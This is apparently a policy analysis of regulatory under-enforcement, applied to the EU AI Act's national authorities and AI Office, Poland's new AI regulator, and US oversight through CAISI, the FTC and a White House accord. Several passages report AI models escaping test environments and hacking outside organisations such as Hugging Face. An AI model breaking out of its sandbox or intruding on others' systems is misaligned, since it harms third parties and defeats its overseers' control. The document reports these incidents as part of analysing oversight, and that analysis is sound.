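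Researchers can learn more from a change in resources if nothing else changes at the same time, but this is rare. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* (2023) describes a study that uses the SEC's stricter treatment of large companies after the act to estimate the agency's preferences. But the act also authorised a much larger budget for the SEC, and the scandals had made strictness popular, so the agency became more able and more willing to enforce at about the same time.

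### When the government chose the shortage

A government may have kept an agency short of staff on purpose, so it helps to separate how the agency uses its resources from how it got them.

Suppose a safety inspectorate needs to make 100 inspections a year. Similar agencies under the same government have enough staff for 80 percent of their work, this one has enough for 60 inspections, and it makes 45. The shortfall of 55 then has three parts:

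- 20 inspections reflect a general scarcity that affects every agency.
- 20 reflect a further shortage at this agency, which the government may have chosen.
- 15 reflect the agency's own failure to use the staff it has, whether through leniency or poor management.

The most important evidence of whether a government is unwilling or unable to enforce its rules is how an inspectorate's staffing compares with that of similar agencies. If hospital, food and factory inspectorates are all equally short of staff, the government is probably saving money. Favouritism is more likely if the shortage affects only the inspectors of an industry it promotes, though a new industry may also have outgrown its inspectorate unintentionally. Outsiders can check whether ministers were warned, how long they ignored the warnings, and how the cost of fixing the shortage compared with what they spent on promoting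 the industry. Bavaria's shortage of tax auditors looks deliberate partly because the state knew the exact shortfall for years.

Pay rules at first seem less like a sign of unwillingness to enforce, because a civil service pay scale usually covers every agency. The scale makes recruiting harder for an inspectorate that needs software engineers than for one that needs clerks, even if nobody intended this. But a government that keeps the scale after learning that its regulator cannot recruit has chosen to leave the problem in place, especially if it has exempted other agencies, as Congress did in 2002 when it let the SEC pay more than the ordinary federal scale. The question of whether pay limits reflect inability or unwillingness also arises for the European Union's AI Office, which has to recruit some of the same specialists as the companies it supervises.

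A deliberate staff shortage is harder to reverse than forbearance, because an inspectorate that has lost its engineers may need years to replace them. Firms can therefore rely on a shortage more than on a minister's goodwill. A shortage may also be more dangerous, because a government that wants to enforce the rules strictly after an accident could not do so quickly.

### How politics reaches the inspector

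Even where politics seems to explain leniency, researchers often do not say what they mean by politics. Short reviewed studies of enforcement and compliance and found that many left out political variables. Others defined politics in very different ways or not at all, and the mechanisms by which it was supposed to affect enforcement were "thinly hypothesized or simply ignored".

Her criticism applies to some of the five main studies more than others. The Chinese study has the clearest mechanism, since superiors used the readings to decide promotions. Heese describes how politicians could plausibly influence the SEC, since the president appoints its commissioners, Congress sets its budget, and the commissioners approve every case. But he has no record of a commissioner blocking a case to protect jobs. The steel study's model includes a regulator who cares about local communities, but no politicians.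 The state bank examiners may also have acted out of sympathy for their neighbours, without pressure from a governor or legislature.

The right remedy depends on why inspectors hold back. Protecting an agency's head from dismissal could help if ministers are telling inspectors to hold back, but not if inspectors do so because they live in the same town as the workers. Evidence from inside the agency would better show which reason applies. Researchers could compare the cases staff recommended with those their superiors approved, or look at what happened to a case after a politician contacted the agency. They could also find the step at which favoured firms drop out of the enforcement process, as Heese began to do with the SEC's letters.

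### From established industries to growing ones

Most of these studies concern established or declining industries. Steel companies were closing plants, and the banks and large employers already had workers who might have lost their jobs because of enforcement. China's economy was growing fast, but most of its polluting factories did not belong to a new industry that the government was trying to create. A young industry has fewer workers to protect, so one might expect officials to treat it more strictly.

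Officials may instead protect a new industry more than an established one, because they also care about jobs they hope to create. Suppose strict enforcement adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a steel plant with 5,000 workers will close, for an expected loss of 500 jobs. Suppose also that a new industry employs only 500 people, but officials expect it to employ 20,000 in ten years. If strict enforcement reduces its chance of success by the same 10 points, the expected loss is 2,000 future jobs. Officials will then protect the new industry more if they value a future job at more than a quarter of a present one.

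Governments may value the jobs a new industry could create less than existing jobs. Steelworkers know that their jobs are at risk and can vote accordingly, but people who would work in a new industry do not yet know that they will. A minister who has promised a new industry may still protect it for the sake of her reputation, and investors can press her to do so. Officials do sometimes protect an industry for its promise, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when nuclear power was still a small industry and the commission was anxious not to hold it back. But that is one case, and the American studies of banks, steel and company accounts cannot show how common such protection is.

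Lack of capacity probably explains more of the leniency in a new industry than it did in steel. Steel regulators had long experience with furnace smoke and the equipment to measure it. In a new industry, the hazards are less familiar, and most of the experts may work for the firms. These studies therefore make it plausible that governments would choose to go easy on a growing industry, but they probably understate how much a lack of expertise would limit even a determined regulator.

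### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect if each of the seven explanations is the main one. A single case can fit several explanations, and officials may give a respectable reason instead of the real one, so the last column is usually the most informative.

| Explanation | Who is spared | When enforcement tightens | Where the enforcer sits | What reason officials give | What would count against it |
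|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised firms | Firms with the most at stake and the best access | When a scandal rouses the public or the firms disagree | Anywhere the firms have influence, including an independent agency | The rule is impractical or too expensive | Firms that never lobbied get the same leniency |
| Regulatory competition | Firms that can move or invest elsewhere | When rival jurisdictions tighten or a central enforcer takes over | In the government that hosts the firms | Firms will leave | Firms that cannot move get the same leniency |
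| Industrial policy | The industry the government has chosen, whether or not it asked | When the industry matures or loses favour | Within reach of ministers responsible for growth | The industry needs time to develop | Enforcement is just as weak in similar industries that the government does not promote |
| Agency design | Firms that the governing majority wants to protect | When power changes hands or the agency gains real independence | Under politicians who control its budget or cases | Elected leaders should control enforcement | Insulated agencies are just as lenient with the same firms |
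| Dual mandate | Firms whose success counts as the agency's own | When safety becomes as visible as promotion, or another agency takes it over | Inside the body that promotes the industry | Safety and growth support each other | A separate agency with the same staff, money and political backing is no stricter |
| Limited capacity | Firms that are distant, complex or good at hiding breaches | When money, skilled staff or legal powers arrive | Anywhere | There are too few qualified people | Officials drop easy cases against favoured firms, or extra resources change nothing |
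| Sound policy | Firms whose breaches do less harm than enforcement would | When evidence shows that the harm is greater | Anywhere that can measure costs and harm | Stricter enforcement would do more harm than good | Officials do not look for evidence of harm, or ignore it when they find it |

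## Enforcement of the European Union's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, while it was paying to build up a European AI industry. This makes the Act a useful test of the seven explanations in a young industry, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not punish the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that legislators wanted the Act to promote the use of AI and support innovation as well as protect people from harm. An official who is lenient with a company can therefore cite the law's own purposes.

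### Who enforces what

The Act distinguishes AI systems from the models they are built on. A system is a product with a particular use, such as a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can do many tasks. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules for systems, and those rules are stricter for riskier systems.

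| Rules | Main enforcer | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as reading workers' emotions | National authorities | February 2025, with full enforcement from August 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models | AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | National authorities | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
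| High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | National authorities | December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products | €15 million or 3% |

The limit for a large company is the higher of the two amounts. Each country must name a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale. The AI Office also supervises some systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

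The AI Office can demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act's 3 percent cap on fines is based on the previous year's turnover, so the maximum fine is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current turnover. If a developer's turnover doubles from €20 billion to €40 billion in a year, the most it can be fined is €600 million, or 1.5 percent of its current turnover. If releasing a model before finishing the required risk assessment would earn the developer an extra €150 million, the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of paying is above 25 percent.

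### An enforcer inside the department that promotes AI

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, which also runs much of the EU's promotion of its AI industry. Its programmes include AI factories, which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers, and GenAI4EU, which supports European uses of generative AI. The AI Office does some of this promotion itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the office briefed the Act's advisory forum on both its enforcement and its innovation work. One commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both enforcement and innovation.

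In practice, the AI Office has a dual mandate to promote AI and regulate it, and it has few of the features that insulate an agency from political pressure. It has no budget or legal personality of its own, and the Commission can move the Office's head to another post. The Commission, whose members are political appointees, also formally decides on fines.

The conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it may be milder at the AI Office than it was at the Atomic Energy Commission, because most of the frontier AI developers the Office regulates are American, while the firms it promotes are European. A fine on OpenAI would not count as a failure of European industrial policy. The conflict is stronger over Mistral, a French developer, and over European companies that build products on American models. Doing both jobs may also teach the staff more about the technology. But if the jobs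 compete for the same few engineers, the dual-mandate model predicts that the less visible one will be done less well.

### The missing national authorities

Most governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. About a month later, seven countries had appointed a regulator, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone*. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) reports that by early 2026 nine had officially done so and ten more were in the process. In November 2026 Politico reported that 16 countries were still late. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of that report, says that ten of the 16 had made only a provisional decision on their authorities and that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen any.

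Progress was slow. Between early 2026 and November, the number of countries that had finished rose from nine to 11, and the number that had not properly started fell from eight to six. Other counts are lower because they measure something else. Marcelin found eight countries on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. A month later, Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law. Belgium's status depends on the definition used. Cullen International listed it among the countries that had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulator, but Politico counted it among the six with no authority.

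The delay in designating authorities has practical effects because, although the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, its bans and labelling rules do. The Commission expects complaints from individuals to be an essential part of enforcing the bans and labelling rules, but a worker in Austria whose employer uses banned emotion-recognition software has no designated AI authority to complain to.

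A lack of money and experts explains some of the delay in enforcing the Act. PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* reports that Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing AI specialists to companies that pay far more. Governments have also been slow to promote AI. In late October 2026 the body running a €30 billion programme for seven large AI computing centres extended the deadline for bids. mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026) reports that this was the second consecutive postponement, and that governments needed time to finish their budgets. If governments were delaying enforcement to help the industry, they would be expected to provide its subsidies on time.

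The comparison is imperfect, because promising a share of €30 billion is much harder than naming an existing regulator. Fifteen months is a long time to choose between a telecoms authority and a data protection authority. Industrial policy does not convincingly explain the delay either, because none of the six countries without an authority is home to a frontier AI developer, and the Commission would police such a developer anyway. The six governments could be protecting the employers, banks and hospitals that use AI, though nobody has shown this.

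Hungary may have a different motive. It passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events, which legal experts believe the AI Act prohibits, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. An independent Hungarian authority would have to decide whether its own government was breaking the law. Governments are large users of AI, so some may be reluctant to create an enforcer that could rule against them, regardless of what they want for the industry.

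The Commission can take governments to court for missing the deadline. In November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking it to start formal proceedings. In EDRi's open letter *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), 31 civil society groups had already complained that member states were missing deadlines "as the Commission cheers them on". They objected to the Commission's plan to reopen its digital laws. The plan gave governments a reason to wait, because a minister who expects the rules to change in a few months can reasonably put off building an office to enforce them.

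### The postponement of the high-risk duties

For much of 2025, governments and companies asked for the AI Act to be delayed. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June, as did Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and the author of an influential report on European competitiveness, in September. That month a Commission official told the European Parliament that a general moratorium was "not on the table". In November, shortly after France and Germany had asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone those rules but leave most of the Act in force.

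The final version, *Rozporządzenie Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It delayed most high-risk duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It gave systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The legislature made the delay openly, by changing the law, so it is not under-enforcement as usually defined. There was also a good argument for it. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards to turn them into tests that a company can run. The European standards bodies were late with those standards. Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) reports that the Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count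 as high-risk. Inspectors who enforced the duties in August would have had to invent their own tests, and a company could have passed in one country and failed in another.

But public bodies caused much of the unreadiness that justified the delay. The delay makes the commitment problem worse. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent its money early and gained nothing over a rival that waited. Companies will take the December 2027 deadline less seriously if they expect another postponement. In the earlier factory example, firms stopped complying once they thought the chance of enforcement was below 20 percent.

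The same regulation acts sooner against a different harm. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows somebody has harmed her, but a job applicant rarely learns that a program rejected him unfairly. The contrast fits the theory that unorganised beneficiaries lose unless the public can picture a victim. The difference could also be sound policy, since banning one kind of product requires fewer technical standards than regulating accuracy.

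### Poland's new authority

Poland did more than most countries to create a specialised enforcer, but it left the enforcer dependent on the ministry that promotes AI. Most governments divide the work among existing regulators. France, for example, plans to involve 14 bodies. Króliński explains that Poland chose to create a single new regulator, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish). The government argued that AI specialists were scarce and that a dozen regulators would bid against each other for them.

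Early drafts of the law gave KRiBSI a Bureau with its own legal personality to do its daily work. The Finance Ministry objected to the cost. By February 2026 the government had dropped the Bureau and put the supporting staff in the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which would also administer the budget.

Parliament did not bring the Bureau back. RMF24's *Co dalej z AI w Polsce?* reports that the lower house, the Sejm, passed the bill with mostly editorial amendments on 11 June 2026, by 421 votes to three with 18 abstentions. The final law is dated 3 July, the president signed it on 24 July, and most of it took effect on 11 August. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm*, written in September, confirms that the ministry provides KRiBSI's organisational support.

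The result is a mixture of strong and weak protections:

| Feature of an insulated agency | What KRiBSI has |
|---|---|
| Secure term for its head | Yes: five years, and the Senate must consent to appointment and dismissal |
| Protected budget | No: the ministry administers the money |
| Its own staff | No: the ministry provides them |
| Separate legal personality | No: the plan for it disappeared with the Bureau |
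| Final say over cases | Yes, subject to appeal to a court in Warsaw |

The competition, telecoms, financial and broadcasting regulators also have seats on KRiBSI, which makes it harder for a minister to dictate a decision, but he could still leave an investigation short of staff. The minister has an interest in growth. He can fund AI research, and Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026) reports that he told the Sejm that whoever wins the AI race today will win the economic race tomorrow. KRiBSI has a dual mandate too, since its legal tasks include supporting innovation.

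Its first head, Pamela Krzypkowska, also came from the ministry. The Sejm elected her in September as the only candidate, by 271 votes to 24 with 140 abstentions. She had been responsible for Poland's national language model and for building two AI factories. The impact assessment for the bill, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), named her as the contact for its content. Officials who know the technology this well are rare, and OKO.press' *Państwowa Komisja ds. AI* describes her as highly competent. But she would be judging her own earlier work if KRiBSI ever had to investigate a system built on the national language model.

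Civil society groups questioned her about independence at a public hearing that they had campaigned for. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* reports that she replied that innovation and safety were not a zero-sum game, and that a regulator who does not know how customers use a system cannot check it properly. In terms of the dual-mandate model, she was claiming that the two tasks help each other. Her priorities included regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. She promised early inspections of emotion-recognition systems at work and of apps that produce fake nude pictures.

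The Finance Ministry's objection seems to have been more about saving money than sparing AI companies, since finance ministries generally resist new offices. But saving money is a less complete explanation given that the office of Poland's financial supervisor has separate legal personality and the firms it supervises pay for it. The difference fits the theory that governments more readily insulate agencies whose job is to reassure investors than agencies that protect scattered individuals. However, this is only one comparison, and the financial supervisor is older and has many more firms to share the cost.

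The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* says that national authorities should be independent, impartial and unbiased. Poland at least has an authority, KRiBSI, but its dependence on the ministry makes its independence and impartiality harder to guarantee. The title of Germany's draft law of September 2025 likewise combined market surveillance with the promotion of innovation, as Technology's Legal Edge notes.

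### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with it.

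Lawyers describe the legal force of the AI Office's requests for information differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Where the AI Office supervises an AI system, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it sends a false or misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission require the documents it needs to check compliance.

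A Commission official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Cooperative enforcement is different from forbearance if firms that refuse to cooperate face tougher action. Within weeks, the AI Office sent formal requests to 30 companies that had stayed away from the dialogue. It will have to go further if some of them still publish nothing.

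The more serious test of enforcement involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that mistakenly gave it internet access. The AI Office asked both companies for information in October and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

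In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had announced no formal case against a model developer under the Act and had fined nobody.

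The Commission had a defensible reason not to pursue these incidents. The Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale, and some lawyers think it does not cover models still in testing. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission can also argue that developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. A regulator looking for an excuse not to act would have preferred the narrower reading of the Act. The broader reading will probably be challenged in court, where the Commission could lose.

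Before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use them quickly and "with confidence and resolve". One of them, Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that dramatic incidents would draw all the attention to cyberattacks and loss of control. The multitask model supports her concern, because biased models usually get less press coverage than escaped AI agents.

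### Too few specialists

The AI Office has about 145 staff, according to a Commission official quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. An AI researcher estimated that about 35 of them supervised the most powerful models, and according to the article, that work probably needs more than 150 people. These figures are rough, and the estimate of how many people are needed comes from people who want stricter supervision. Still, a team of 35 would struggle to investigate two large developers, examine replies from 30 other companies and test new models at the same time.

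Recruitment is slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales cannot match AI companies' salaries. The shortage is at least partly the EU's choice. It knew before August 2026 that it would be competing with those companies for engineers, and it could have created a special pay scale, as the US Congress did for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

How the Commission assigns its existing staff is better evidence of its priorities. If the estimate of 35 safety supervisors is right, about three-quarters of the AI Office's staff do other work. Some of that work is also enforcement, such as checking copyright policies, and some is industrial promotion. Moving engineers from innovation programmes to model testing would require no change in pay. If the number of safety supervisors stayed at 35 while the promotional teams grew, that would be hard to explain by a staff shortage alone.

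Outside experts can partly make up for a shortage of permanent staff. The Act created a scientific panel of independent specialists, and the AI Office followed the panel's advice when writing the October requests. But a long legal dispute still requires permanent staff to read the documents, run the tests and defend the findings in court.

### Competitiveness and American threats

European leaders worry that strict rules will leave Europe further behind the United States and China. This worry probably influenced the postponement of the duties for high-risk AI systems, which fall on many European companies. It explains less about enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of these models cannot escape the Act by moving, though they can withhold new models from European customers, and the Commission has no European company to protect in a case against OpenAI.

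The threat from the American government does not depend on any company leaving. After the Commission announced its €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, feared that Washington would also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

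Retaliation could easily cost the EU more than any fine brings in. The EU sells the United States more than €500 billion in goods each year. If trade stayed the same, an extra tariff of one percentage point would cost about €5 billion a year, compared with the maximum fine of €600 million in the earlier example. European car makers and farmers would bear much of that cost, although they have no stake in how OpenAI tests its models. The threat therefore gives other organised industries a reason to lobby against enforcement, while the people the Act protects remain scattered.

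There is little sign so far that the threat has stopped the Commission. It fined Google despite years of American complaints, and it sent its first AI requests a month after Trump's warning. The possible delay of formal proceedings until January could reflect American pressure, but the companies replied only on 24 November, so the time needed to read their replies is enough to explain it. A case that stalled during trade negotiations would be clearer evidence of pressure, as would milder treatment of American developers than of European or Chinese ones for the same breach.

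### What four months without fines can show

The absence of fines is still very weak evidence of the Commission's intentions. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission fined Apple and Meta 13 months after opening proceedings in March 2024. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, it fined X two years after opening a case in December 2023. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would produce a fine between early 2028 and early 2029. Ireland's data protection authority took even longer with its first large platform.

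Suppose an observer initially thinks the Commission is equally likely to be strict or lenient. If a strict enforcer has a 2 percent chance of issuing a fine within four months and a lenient one has no chance, then four months without a fine would raise the probability of leniency to only 50.5 percent. Whether the Commission opens a formal case is more informative. Suppose a strict enforcer has a 70 percent chance of opening one by the end of January 2027 and a lenient one has a 20 percent chance. An opened case would then raise the probability of strictness to 78 percent. If January passed without one, the probability of leniency would be 73 percent.

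Whatever their reasons, sixteen national governments broke the law by missing a deadline by more than a year. In the six countries that have chosen nobody to enforce the Act, companies have little reason to fear a fine under it for a banned practice.

Slow fines are a particular problem in AI, even if the Commission intends to impose them. A developer may replace a model several times in the two years a case takes, so it could earn most of the profit from a breach before paying anything. The AI Office's power to order corrections is therefore probably a better deterrent than its power to fine, if it can finish the tests needed to justify an order while the model is still in use.

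## AI oversight in the United States and the United Kingdom

Unlike the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no national safety law written for frontier AI developers and rely largely on voluntary arrangements. A government that lets a company break a voluntary promise is not under-enforcing regulation, because the company has not broken a rule.

Some binding rules do apply to AI companies. American law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and restricts exports of advanced chips, and several states have passed their own AI laws. British regulators can apply general competition, privacy and online safety law. Officials could under-enforce any of these rules, so the way they apply them matters, as does the reason there are so few.

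### The Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is the main federal body that tests frontier models. President Biden's administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. It studies risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and is also supposed to resist foreign regulation that burdens American companies.

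CAISI tests models under agreements that companies sign voluntarily. It can't require companies to submit models, delay a release or fine anyone, and the Commerce secretary can change its job at any time. Because the Commerce Department also promotes exports of American AI, CAISI has a dual mandate in practice. But unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, it has no safety rules to enforce. The risk is that it will test too leniently or withhold its findings, since a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating.

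The Commerce Department does enforce the limits on chip exports, and critics have attacked its record. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that by May the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Those approvals were an open policy choice rather than under-enforcement.

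US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating suspected smuggling by Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise. Then lawyers for Nvidia, which supplied Megaspeed with chips, contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed only in November 2026, after the press had reported on the case. The referral could mean that Nvidia's lawyers influenced the agents, but investigators also routinely pass suspected crimes to prosecutors.

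### Reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the nearest thing the United States has to a national enforcer for AI, because it can sue any company that treats consumers unfairly or deceives them. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan put leniency towards a growing industry in writing, which governments rarely do. It called for a review of every investigation the FTC had begun under Biden, to ensure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and for the FTC to change or cancel old orders that imposed such a burden.

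In December 2025 the FTC cited the Action Plan when it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against the case in 2024, before Trump returned to office. He thought the law should not ban a tool merely because some customers might misuse it, so the plan may have given him a reason to do what he already thought right. One cancelled order against a small company is also weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a frontier developer.

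### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC's commissioners were once much freer to ignore a president's plan. Under a 1914 law, a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds, and Slaughter sued. The dismissals left two commissioners, both Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

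In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president. They reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss at will the officials who use that power to carry out the law. In 1935 the Court had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from such dismissal because their work was more like that of a court or a legislature. The majority overruled whatever remained of that decision because today's FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them.

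The majority also argued that officials whom the president cannot dismiss often become more obedient to Congress. Landis's 1960 account of the federal agencies gives this some support, since Congress controlled their money whatever their legal status. In her dissent, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Constitution's text, history and long practice allow Congress to limit the grounds for dismissal. She thought the ruling treated the president's duty to execute the laws as permission to defy them.

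The ruling applies beyond the FTC. CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that the heads of more than two dozen agencies had similar protection from removal. The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect officials at the Federal Reserve and certain specialised courts.

Congress can still give a regulator its own staff, legal personality and income from a levy. But if the agency investigates and sues companies, Congress can no longer protect its heads from being dismissed by the president before their fixed terms end. Poland's new AI regulator, whose head the government cannot dismiss without the Senate's consent, would therefore be unconstitutional as an American federal agency. A president can also influence how an agency spends a protected budget by threatening to dismiss its heads.

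This worsens the commitment problem, though how much depends on timing. A factory owner may still comply if enforcement seems likely enough, even if it would come ten years later under a president nobody can predict. A frontier developer may replace a model within months, so it mainly needs to know what the current president wants.

### An inquiry that does not fit the pattern

The FTC has nevertheless begun to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the country's most important AI companies. In *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September 2026, a day after industry leaders signed a friendly agreement at the White House. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirms that the agency subpoenaed documents in October.

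The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also intends to make senior executives testify. In September, Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody and cause harm.

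The inquiry is good evidence against a simple version of the thesis, because the commissioners opened it even though, after *Slaughter*, the president could have dismissed them for doing so. Political control makes an agency follow its superiors' wishes, and superiors sometimes want enforcement, especially when a series of hacking incidents has alarmed the public.

The FTC's request for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic is much weaker evidence of strictness than an order limiting how they test their agents would be. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* points out that Ferguson also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which seems to care more about American leadership in AI than about regulation. The FTC's powers are also weaker than its demands suggest, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead,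 it obtains an order and seeks fines if the company breaks it.

### The White House accord

The agreement of 29 September 2026 is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign.

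The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight for frontier models:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and stop it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

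Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed cases where their own models reached systems outside their tests.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit, because the accord provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

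Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. Suppose an auditor expects 30 million in future fees from a developer and sees a 40 percent chance of losing the client if it reports a serious failing. Reporting the failing would then cost it 12 million on average. If hiding the failing would cost it 100 million in lost business if discovered, reporting is more profitable only when the chance of discovery is above 12 percent. Accountants have the same incentive to hide failings, but regulators oversee them and shareholders can sue them.

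The FTC could still make the accord partly enforceable by treating a company's claims about its controls as deceptive if the company does not run them. To do this, the FTC would have to sue companies over an accord the president negotiated, while its own chairman sits on the president's AI task force.

### Washington against state laws

The Trump administration doesn't control the officials who enforce state laws, so it has had to oppose those laws openly.

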